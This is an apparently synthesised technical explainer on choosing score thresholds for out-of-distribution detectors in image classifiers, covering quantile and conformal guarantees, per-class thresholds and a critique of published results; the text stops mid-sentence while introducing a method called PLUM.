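# Per-class thresholds for out-of-distribution detection: setting them by quantiles and what they guarantee

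## What does the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector decide?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a classifier learned to label. It is needed because a classifier can give such inputs one of the labels it was trained on. CIFAR-10, for instance, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, dog and truck. An image classifier trained on it gives every image one of those ten labels, even an image of an apple, because it has no output for "none of these".

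An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score, compares the score with a threshold, and either accepts the classifier's label or rejects the input. Depending on the application, rejection can mean requesting human intervention, moving towards a safe state, or making no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). Designers usually choose the threshold so that the detector accepts a fixed share of in-distribution inputs, most often 95%. A single threshold may reject far more inputs from one class than from another, so designers can instead set a separate threshold for each class.

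An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same population as the classifier's training and validation data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that population, typically from a class the classifier does not know. For image classification, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as OOD if its label matches no training class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein are stricter and require that no object of a known class appear anywhere in the image. If "plane" is a training class and "sky" is not, a photograph labeled "sky" that shows a plane is OOD under the first definition but not the second.

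### The score and the rule

Write s(x) for the score of an input x and t for the threshold. A higher score always means "more like ID data" here. The rule is:

- accept x if s(x) ≥ t
- reject x if s(x) < t

Many papers use the opposite sign. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) scores how foreign an input looks and flags it when the score reaches the threshold. Multiplying the scores and threshold by −1 gives the form above.

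Two common scores come straight from the classifier's output. For K classes, a neural network computes K unbounded numbers called logits, z₁(x) to z_K(x), and the largest one determines the label. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these:

s(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the predicted class's probability as a baseline score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They warned against reading it as the probability that the classifier is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class received a probability of 91% on average. But a random digit still outscored a random noise image about 90% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters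 for a threshold, so a score can be useful even when it is badly misleading as a probability.

The *maximum logit* skips the softmax:

s(x) = max_k z_k(x)

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the maximum logit as the score because the softmax divides a fixed total among the classes. If two classes look alike, an ordinary image of either may receive a middling probability for both. In an invented example with ten classes, a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight, so its maximum softmax probability is 0.50. A photograph of an apple, which belongs to none of the classes, gets a logit of 3 for one class and 0 for the other nine, so its maximum softmax probability is 0.69. By this score, the apple looks more like in-distribution data than the dog does. The maximum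 logits, 10 for the dog and 3 for the apple, rank them correctly.

Distance-based scores instead use the network's internal features. For example, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) uses the negative distance to the nearest class mean, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the negative distance to the k-th nearest training example.

### Four outcomes

An input is either ID or OOD, and the detector either accepts or rejects it.

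| | Accept: s(x) ≥ t | Reject: s(x) < t |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | Correct acceptance. Share of ID inputs: acceptance rate, or true positive rate (TPR) | False alarm. Share of ID inputs: false alarm rate |
| **OOD input** | Missed detection. Share of OOD inputs: missed detection rate, or false positive rate (FPR) | Correct rejection |

Each rate is a share of its own row. The false alarm rate is one minus the acceptance rate, and neither depends on how many OOD inputs turn up. The target false alarm rate is written α, so a designer who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs sets α = 0.05. Raising t rejects more inputs of both kinds, which means more false alarms and fewer missed detections. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off with the sign of the score reversed.

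"Correct acceptance" refers only to the detector's decision. If the detector accepts a photograph of a dog and the classifier then labels the dog a cat, the acceptance still counts as correct in the table.

Authors disagree about whether ID or OOD is the positive class, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check what "true positive" and "false positive" mean in each. Here ID is the positive class throughout. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found some papers that treat ID as positive, others that treat OOD as positive, and some that never state their choice. The convention also changed between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. Yang and colleagues counted ID inputs as positive in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted OOD inputs as positive a year later. When OOD is the positive class,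 a "false positive" is a rejected ID input, which is a false alarm in the table above.

### From a list of scores to a threshold

A quantile is a cut-off that leaves a chosen share of a list below it. Suppose a detector gives these scores to twenty ID images, sorted from lowest to highest:

0.41, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.67, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99

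The lowest 5% of twenty scores is one score, 0.41. With t = 0.52, the rule accepts the 19 scores at or above the threshold, or 95%. In general, t is the largest value with at most a fraction α of the scores strictly below it. For n distinct scores, t is the score in position k + 1 from the bottom, where k is αn rounded down. With α = 0.10, k = 2 and t = 0.58, so the rule accepts 18 of the 20 scores.

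*DSDE* (2024) defines the threshold slightly differently, as the smallest value at which the share of scores at or below it reaches α, and its detector accepts only scores strictly above the threshold. On this list, the threshold becomes 0.41 and the detector accepts the same nineteen images.

Small lists allow only coarse choices. With twenty scores and α = 0.04, k is zero, and the rule rejects nothing on the list. The 95% also applies only to these twenty images. Among new ID images, the share scoring at least 0.52 may be higher or lower, by an amount that depends on how many scores were used to compute the quantile.

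The calculation uses no OOD data. This is convenient because nobody can collect a representative sample of all possible OOD inputs, but it leaves the second row of the table undetermined.

### FPR95, and two ways to arrive at a threshold

For the second row, researchers report FPR95, the missed detection rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example above, if seven of twenty apple pictures score 0.52 or more, FPR95 is 35%. A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector whose scores don't help distinguish ID from OOD inputs has an FPR95 near 95%.

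Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used FPR95 to compare the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, FPR95 averaged 41.3% for the maximum softmax probability and 35.8% for the maximum logit across several sets of OOD images. The gap was wider on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, where the figures were 53.0% and 36.6% respectively.

These figures depend heavily on the OOD images. Müller and Hein reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO, a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked image by image for objects of known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) later built a set of 655 OOD images that had been mislabeled in ImageNet's own validation data. No combination of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR95 below 51% on this set.

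OOD sets that contain objects of known classes also distort the measure. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the images from one set and 57.0% from another. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the evaluation counts a missed detection.

The disagreement over which inputs are "positive" causes the most confusion with FPR95. If OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, rather than the share of OOD inputs accepted when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports both, under separate names. The two can differ widely. In a simulation by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, one detector rejected 46% of ID inputs at the threshold that caught 95% of OOD inputs, and missed 80%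 of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two definitions by treating OOD as positive but measuring the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the intended quantity is presumably the share of OOD inputs accepted.

FPR95 also gives little guidance on setting a threshold in practice. In a benchmark, the researcher typically uses the test scores to find the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID test images, then measures the missed detections at that threshold. The acceptance rate is 95% by construction, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a threshold chosen earlier would have achieved it. Under the reverse convention, the threshold comes from the OOD scores, so it also changes whenever the OOD set does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed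 system needs one threshold for all inputs. They recommend tuning it on ID data, or on OOD data not used in the final evaluation, and then keeping it fixed across all OOD test sets.

An *operating threshold* is a cut-off fixed in advance in this way. Its acceptance rate on later inputs can miss the target, so it makes sense to ask what a quantile guarantees.

### Why the data come in separate sets

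Setting and checking an operating threshold takes three sets of labelled ID data:

- The training set fits the classifier, and also any class means or stored examples that the score uses.
- The validation set, which statisticians call the calibration set, supplies the scores for the quantile.
- The test set shows how the finished detector behaves on inputs that influenced neither the classifier nor the threshold.

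For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use 50,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 9,000 test images. The validation set has about 100 images per class if the classes are equally common. Their ImageNet-1K benchmark has 5,000 validation images for 1,000 classes, or about five per class, which is few for estimating a separate quantile for each class.

Setting the quantile on training data can give the wrong false-alarm rate, because the network has adapted to those images and their scores may not resemble the scores of new images from the same classes. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this across 96 combinations of data and model, with a target of 10% false alarms. Thresholds set on training data produced 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data produced 10.0%. (Balachandran calls this rate "FPR", following the reverse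 convention.) The gap came from a difference between training and test data in the spread of the network's features, and shifting the average of the features to match did not reduce it.

Tuning a detector on the test set causes a milder version of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier studies tuned their detectors' settings on the same ID and OOD images they later reported results for, which makes the results too optimistic. Choosing the best of many detectors also depends on data, so it should use a set separate from those used for calibration and final evaluation. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) therefore divides its held-out ID data into three parts, one for each of these steps.

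### What can change after deployment

Even a carefully separated validation set describes ID inputs as they were when someone collected them.

*Label shift* is a change in class proportions while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses the same definition. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might receive twice as many images of trucks as before and half as many of birds, while the trucks and birds look the same as they did.

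*Within-class shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs within a class. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. The photograph is still an ID input because it shows a dog, but its score may fall below a threshold set on sharp photographs.

*Contamination* is the presence of OOD inputs in the data used to set or update thresholds, and π is their share of that data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) models a contaminated calibration set as a mixture of draws from the ID distribution and draws from another distribution. An OOD input that arrives for classification counts as contamination only if its score is later used to compute the quantile.

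## What does a quantile of validation scores guarantee?

The earlier example set a threshold of 0.52 from twenty validation scores, and that threshold accepted exactly 95% of them. But a threshold set at the plain quantile of twenty scores rejects, on average, 2 in 21 new ID images, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%. A small correction removes the excess. The rejection rate still varies with which validation images happened to be available, and the size of that variation can be calculated. For now, all ID inputs form one population and share one threshold.

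### The corrected quantile

Given n validation scores and a target false alarm rate α:

1. Sort the scores in ascending order: s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_n.
2. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down.
3. If k is at least 1, set t = s_k. Accept x if s(x) ≥ t and reject it otherwise.
4. If k = 0, accept everything.

For the twenty scores and α = 0.05, α(n + 1) is 1.05, so k = 1 and the threshold is the lowest score, 0.41. The detector accepts all twenty validation images, but on average it rejects 1 in 21 new ID images (4.8%).

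Step 4 applies when there are too few scores for the target, which means fewer than 19 for α = 5% or fewer than 99 for α = 1%. *VAE-Inf* (2026), whose scores have the opposite sign, sets the threshold to plus infinity in this case.

Many papers write the rule as a p-value instead of a threshold:

p(x) = (1 + number of validation scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α. This gives the same decisions as the four steps, because p(x) ≤ α exactly when s(x) is below s_k. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses this form.

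### The rank argument

The proof requires the n validation scores and the score of the new ID input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite set (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A random split of one image collection into validation and test images therefore satisfies this requirement.

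Suppose that no two scores are equal, and sort all n + 1 of them together. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. It lies below s_k exactly when at most k − 1 validation scores lie below it, which puts it in one of the k lowest positions. Hence:

P(the detector rejects a new ID input) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Rounding lowers the false alarm rate by less than 1/(n + 1), so the rate does not fall far below the target.

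The plain quantile takes the score in position ⌊αn⌋ + 1, so by the same argument its average false alarm rate is (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 scores and α = 5%, that is 51/1001, or 5.09%, compared with 4.995% for the corrected version, a difference few people would care about. With 20 scores, the rates are 9.5% for the plain quantile and 4.8% for the corrected version.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) ranks equal scores in random order, which makes every rank equally likely again. Whatever that order, a new score strictly below s_k still gets one of the k lowest ranks, so the probability of rejection is at most k/(n + 1). This bound holds only if the detector accepts scores equal to the threshold. Suppose 10% of ID inputs score exactly 0 and none score lower. With α = 5% and a large validation set, the threshold is almost certainly 0. The detector then rejects no ID inputs if it accepts ties,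 but 10% of them if it rejects ties.

The argument holds for any classifier, any shape of score distribution and any quality of score. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the same false alarm target, even though it couldn't distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

A score can also come from a batch of inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* applies the test to statistics computed from batches of tabular data. It defines a batch as in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the validation batches, since the density of real data usually has no sharp edge. The same holds for single images. With α = 5%, the detector rejects some unusual ID images by design.

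### One validation set, one realised rate

The probability k/(n + 1) is an *average guarantee*, meaning that it averages over random draws of both the validation set and the new input. But a deployed detector uses one threshold, set from one validation set, for every later input. If that threshold is too high, the resulting errors do not average out over time.

Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys an expensive data set and builds a detector from it. The guarantee holds on average across many such companies, each with its own data, but gives little assurance to any one of them. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same objection to earlier OOD detectors, whose false alarm guarantees held only on average over validation sets.

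For independent data and continuous scores, the spread around the average follows an exact law. Let F(v) be the share of the ID population that scores below v. Applying F to a validation score gives its place in the population: a value of 0.03 means that 3% of ID inputs score lower. Whatever the shape of the score distribution, these places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The realised false alarm rate is F(s_k), so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

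F(s_k) ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

- mean: k/(n + 1)
- variance: k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, k is 50 and the realised rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of validation sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

The standard deviation of the realised false alarm rate is roughly 1/√k of its mean, so strict targets need far more data. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped image generators, uses 10,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, so k = 10 and the standard deviation is almost a third of the mean. Small validation sets have the same problem at looser targets. With 100 scores and a target of 10%, more than one validation set in twenty gives a false alarm rate above 15%.

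Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the law on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with about 530,000 extra images. They split these into 53 separate validation sets of 10,000 images and set a threshold from each, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. They then measured the actual rate on the remaining images, more than 520,000 each time, so the measurement error was very small. The law here is Beta(1000, 9001), which has a mean of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 measured rates, and its parameters were very close to 1000 and 9001. Because every image came from the same collection, the experiment supports the law where its assumptions hold but does not test whether a deployed detector meets them.

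The shared threshold also matters when pooling evidence over many inputs, for example to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The p-values of two new ID inputs are slightly correlated because both depend on the same validation scores. Bates and colleagues show that this correlation can make Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, give too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as validation scores, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

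### A guarantee for the validation set in hand

A *high-confidence guarantee* bounds the realised false alarm rate itself, except with a small probability δ. The threshold is still one of the sorted validation scores, but k is now the largest whole number for which

P(Beta(k, n + 1 − k) > α) ≤ δ

If even k = 1 fails this condition, the detector has to accept everything.

A binomial distribution gives the same condition. The realised rate exceeds α exactly when at most k − 1 of the n validation scores come from the lowest-scoring fraction α of the population. Each score comes from there with probability α, so the condition is:

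P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved that this condition is sufficient in general, and also necessary if the scores are continuous. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) applies it to OOD detectors and finds the right k by bisection search over the Beta distribution.

The lowest usable threshold, k = 1, shows how much data the guarantee needs. The threshold is then the lowest validation score, and it is too high only if all n scores missed the lowest-scoring fraction α of the population. This happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the requirement is:

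(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the validation set needs at least 59 examples. For a rate of at most 1% at the same confidence, it gives 298.1, so the set needs at least 299. These figures are for one threshold, and a guarantee that holds for many classes at once requires more examples.

With fewer validation samples than the minimum, no validation score used as the threshold can give the guarantee. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, gives the example of 150 images of defect-free products. These are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence. For a target of 1%, even the most lenient finite threshold reaches only 77.9% confidence.

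The stronger guarantee requires a lower threshold, so the detector accepts more inputs of every kind, including OOD ones. The table compares the two choices of k for α = 5%, with δ = 5% for the high-confidence version.

| Validation scores | k for the average guarantee | Realised false alarm rate: mean (standard deviation) | k for 95% confidence | Mean false alarm rate with that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
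| 59 | 3 | 5.0% (2.8 points) | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% (2.1 points) | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% (0.7 points) | 39 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% (0.2 points) | 464 | 4.6% |

The safety margin takes up about two thirds of the allowed false-alarm rate with 59 examples, but less than a tenth with 10,000.

Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which lowers the target from α to α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and then uses the ordinary k. It is much too conservative here. With 1,000 scores and α = δ = 5%, it lowers the target to 1.1% and gives k = 11, while the exact calculation gives k = 39. The exact calculation takes a computer almost no time, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula.

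Deng tested the exact method with 150 validation images, a target of 10% and 95% confidence. This gives k = 9 and a predicted mean false alarm rate of 6.0%. On one collection of industrial images, Deng tested nine combinations of detector and imaging method, averaging each over three random splits. The measured rates ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second collection, of magnetic tiles, Deng tried two detectors on three splits each. Five of the six rates were below 10%, but the sixth was 12.3%, or 97 false alarms on 786 defect-free images. The guarantee allows such failures about 3% of the time for k = 9. One failure in six is a higher rate, but six results from overlapping splits are too few to show that anything was wrong.

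The high-confidence guarantee also assumes that the designer fixed α beforehand. A designer who wants to compare several values of α before picking one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues construct such bounds by raising the p-values. With 1,000 validation scores and δ = 10%, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

### Tolerance limits and conformal prediction

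Statisticians studied both kinds of guarantee before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1941 Samuel Wilks calculated how large a sample must be for its extreme values to enclose a desired share of a population with a desired probability. Such bounds are called tolerance limits, and the minimum sample sizes of 59 and 299 are one-sided cases. A National Bureau of Standards report by Proschan distinguishes intervals that contain a given share of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of samples.

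Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, uses the same rank argument to turn a classifier's prediction into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. In the inductive, or split, version, one part of the data trains the model and another part supplies the scores. Vovk shows that this version amounts to applying a one-sided Wilks limit to the scores of the held-out examples. The OOD threshold is a simpler use of the same limit because each input has one score and there is no label set to build.

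### What voids the proof

The training-set thresholds in Balachandran's tests missed their target because scores from training images are not exchangeable with scores from new ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between scores computed during and after training. It uses quantiles of the changing scores to guide training, but computes its p-values from a fresh set of scores once the network is fixed. Even then, the calibration images' scores may differ from those of new images if the calibration images influenced the training.

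A subtler mistake is choosing the detector on the same validation set that supplies the threshold. Suppose a designer uses the same validation images to set a threshold for each of twenty detectors, then keeps the detector that misses the fewest OOD images. A detector misses fewer OOD images when its threshold is too high by chance, so this choice favours detectors with such thresholds. The chosen detector's false alarm rate can then exceed the target on average, even though each of the twenty would have met the target if the designer had chosen it in advance.

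Correlated examples reduce the effective size of a validation set. Suppose the set has 1,000 video frames, 50 from each of 20 videos, and all frames from one video get nearly the same score. The 39th-lowest score, which should give 95% confidence of at most 5% false alarms, then comes from the lowest-scoring video, so the threshold is in effect the lowest of 20 independent scores. Its false alarm rate on frames from new videos exceeds 5% with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the real confidence is 64%. Deng advises calibrating on the independent unit, which in a factory might be a production batch or a physical specimen. Here the unit is the video, and 95% confidence would require at least 59 videos.

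A threshold's guarantee no longer applies once the scoring pipeline changes, for example when the designer retrains the classifier, resizes images differently or switches from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit. The designer can restore the guarantee by scoring the validation images again with the new pipeline and recomputing the quantile, as long as those images played no part in the change.

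The pipeline can fail even when nobody has changed it. In one of Deng's runs, two percentiles used to normalise the scores were equal, so the normalisation divided by zero and the required scores were undefined. Deng reported the run as a failure and did not substitute a different score afterwards. New lighting or a new camera, by contrast, changes the inputs.

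## Why give each class its own threshold?

A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs can still reject half the inputs from one class. The guarantees described so far apply to all ID inputs taken together, so they limit the total number of false alarms but not any class's share of them.

### How a total hides its parts

Let w_c be the share of ID inputs that belong to class c, and let A_c be the acceptance rate within that class. The overall acceptance rate is the weighted average:

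A = Σ_c w_c A_c

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the detector accepts every image of nine classes and half the images of the tenth. Its overall acceptance rate is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. This is the worst that can happen to a class of this size. False alarms from class c make up a share w_c(1 − A_c) of all ID inputs, and this share cannot exceed the total false alarm rate α, so:

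A_c ≥ 1 − α/w_c

The bound guarantees nothing for a class that makes up no more than α of the inputs. With 100 equally common classes, a detector could reject every image of five classes and still accept 95% of all images.

How much the false alarm rates differ between classes depends on their score distributions. If F_c(t) is the share of class c that scores below t, a single threshold t satisfies Σ_c w_c F_c(t) = α. When all classes have the same score distribution, each has a false alarm rate of α. Otherwise, classes with low scores get more than their share of false alarms, and the most common classes influence the threshold most.

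Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with microscope images of mouse liver in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. Their network labels each pixel as healthy tissue or as one of several known lesions, and some classes have up to about 3,000 times as many annotated pixels as others. A threshold that accepted 99% of all pixels rejected a significant fraction of the known lesions but almost no healthy tissue.

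Unequal false alarm rates can also be mistaken for a discovery. Physicists search for new particles by looking for a local excess of unusual events along a measured variable. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) divides such a variable into six bins. The mean p-value of ordinary events should be 0.5 in every bin, but with one calibration set for all six, it ranged from 0.66 in the lowest bin to 0.33 in the highest. Too many events in the highest bin therefore seemed unusual, even though they were all ordinary. Calibrating each bin separately kept the mean at 0.5 in all six.

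### Thresholds by predicted class

A designer can even out the rates by computing a quantile for each class. Nobody knows the true class of a new input, but the classifier supplies a predicted one. For a target false alarm rate α:

1. Run the classifier on every validation input, and record the predicted class and the score.
2. Group the scores by predicted class.
3. For each class j with n_j scores, compute k_j = ⌊α(n_j + 1)⌋ and set t_j to the k_j-th lowest score. If k_j = 0, accept every input with that prediction.
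4. For a new input x, find its predicted class j, look up t_j, and accept x if s(x) ≥ t_j.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proposed this scheme for OOD detectors, using the plain quantile in step 3. The scheme requires no retraining.

Suppose the maximum-logit thresholds are 6 for "cat" and 10 for "truck", while a single threshold for all classes would be 7.5. A photograph of a cat with a maximum logit of 7 fails the single threshold but passes the one for cats. A photograph of a bookshelf that the classifier labels "truck" with a logit of 9 passes the single threshold but fails the one for trucks. If the classifier labels the bookshelf "cat" with a logit of 7, however, it passes the threshold for cats but fails the single threshold.

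The rank argument for a single threshold also works within each group. If a new ID image with the prediction "truck" is exchangeable with the validation images with the same prediction, the detector rejects it with probability at most α. This guarantee applies to images predicted to be trucks, which may not be the same as the images that show trucks. Statisticians call calibration within groups "Mondrian", a name that Vovk and others used in 2003.

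*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies the procedure to a classifier of astronomical spectra. If the classifier predicts "CV" (cataclysmic variable, a type of double star) for a spectrum, a p-value of 0.04 means that only 4% of the calibration spectra with that prediction look at least as anomalous. If all classes shared one calibration set, the p-value would instead compare the spectrum with those of every kind of object.

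### What Guarrera and colleagues found

Guarrera and colleagues compared a single threshold with predicted-class thresholds on seven classifiers, aiming for 95% acceptance in each case. Two classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and one each on SVHN's house numbers, the 43 German traffic signs of GTSRB, and ImageNet. WideResNet, DenseNet and AlexNet are the network designs. The table gives the results for the maximum logit, with missed detection rates averaged over many sets of OOD images.

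| Classifier | Class acceptance rates, one threshold | Class acceptance rates, per-class thresholds | Missed detections, one threshold | Missed detections, per-class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 88.9–98.3% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 39% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% | 8% | 8% |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% | 35% |
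| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.5–100% | 93.8–95.0% | 72% | 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

Other scores gave more extreme results. On the traffic signs, a detector based on nearest neighbours accepted 32.5% of the images in its worst class. A detector based on a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data, accepted 0.8% of the images in its worst class, even though its overall rate was 95%.

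Some of the spread under a single threshold is sampling noise. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class, so the measured rate for a class with a true acceptance rate of 95% would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The class rates for the WideResNet had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so most of that spread is real. ImageNet has about 50 test images per class, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with the 4.8 that Guarrera and colleagues measured. Even if all 1,000 classes had a true rate of 95%, the lowest measured rate would probably be in the low 80s. The 72.9% is therefore evidence of a real difference, but it likely exaggerates how low that class's true acceptance rate is.

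The effect on missed detections was mixed. With the maximum logit on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, separate thresholds missed a larger share of images in 18 of the 19 OOD sets and the same share in the other. The largest increase was on photographs of fish, from 30% to 37%. On the traffic signs, the average share missed fell from 50% to 40% for the maximum softmax probability but rose from 49% to 61% for nearest neighbours. Guarrera and colleagues consider the loss slight and well worth accepting. That is fair for most of the classifiers in the table, but the increase on ImageNet was eight points, which is not slight.

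Some of the missed detections in the ImageNet figure are probably correct acceptances. One of the eight OOD sets consists of animal photographs, and ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes. Guarrera and colleagues list only cats, dogs and horses as removed from that set.

### Were the per-class thresholds tested on new data?

The acceptance rates for per-class thresholds are too regular. Setting a threshold from 1,000 validation images gives the acceptance rate a spread of about 0.7 points, and measuring that rate on 1,000 new images adds noise of about 0.7 points. Together they give a spread of about 1 point. Ten classes would then typically cover a range of about 3 points, with roughly half of them above 95%.

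The reported rates on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.03 points, and none exceeds 95.0%. The lowest rate, the highest rate and the standard deviation are identical for all four detectors compared, although they compute quite different scores.

The likely explanation is that Guarrera and colleagues measured the acceptance rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds, though they do not state this. They describe a separate validation set as the usual practice, but their list of data sets gives sizes only for the test sets.

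Counting supports the inference. Suppose that n images set a threshold and the rule rejects ⌊0.05n⌋ + 1 of them, which happens if it also rejects the image whose score equals the threshold. The acceptance rate on those images then depends only on n, and is 94.9% for 1,000 images, 93.3% for 60 and 90.0% for 20. The last two match the lowest rates in the table for the traffic signs and ImageNet, respectively.

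If this is right, the per-class rates are close to 95% by construction, just as the overall rate is in an FPR95 benchmark. They don't measure how evenly the thresholds would treat new images. On CIFAR-10, separate thresholds would probably still have helped, with a measured spread of about 1 point instead of 1.9. On CIFAR-100, with 100 validation and 100 test images per class, the expected spread is 3.1 points, no better than the WideResNet's 3.0 points with a single threshold. Reusing the data doesn't affect the finding that a single threshold treats classes unequally, because it fixes only that threshold's overall rate.

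The same doubt applies to a simulation of changing class proportions. Guarrera and colleagues enlarged each class in the test set by a random factor between 1 and 10 and repeated this 1,000 times. Each class's acceptance rate varied considerably from run to run with a single threshold but stayed almost constant with per-class thresholds. If the thresholds had been fixed beforehand, random resampling would have changed the rates by similar amounts under both schemes. The difference suggests that they recomputed the thresholds in each run, and a recomputed per-class threshold accepts about 95% of its own group whatever the class proportions are.

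A second, more informative simulation used the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and drew two random sets of class proportions, one for setting a single threshold and one for testing it. Over 100,000 trials, the false alarm rate deviated further from 5% as the difference between the two sets grew. A typical deviation was about one percentage point. Guarrera and colleagues argue that even a deviation this small matters, because ID inputs usually make up most of the traffic. For a system that receives a million ID inputs, an increase of one point means 10,000 more false alarms.

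They also warn that an attacker could flood the system with false alarms from certain classes until its operators made it less sensitive. Because the overall false alarm rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, an attacker who submitted only images from the worst group could raise it from 5% to at most that group's rate, which is 8.8% for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet.

### Grouping by something other than class

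An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. Small boxes tend to get different scores from large ones, even when both contain familiar objects. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) therefore sort boxes into eight groups, using four levels of size and whether the box touches the edge of the image. The system can observe both properties directly, so it never puts a box in the wrong group.

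Their method, called PLUM, works in three steps:

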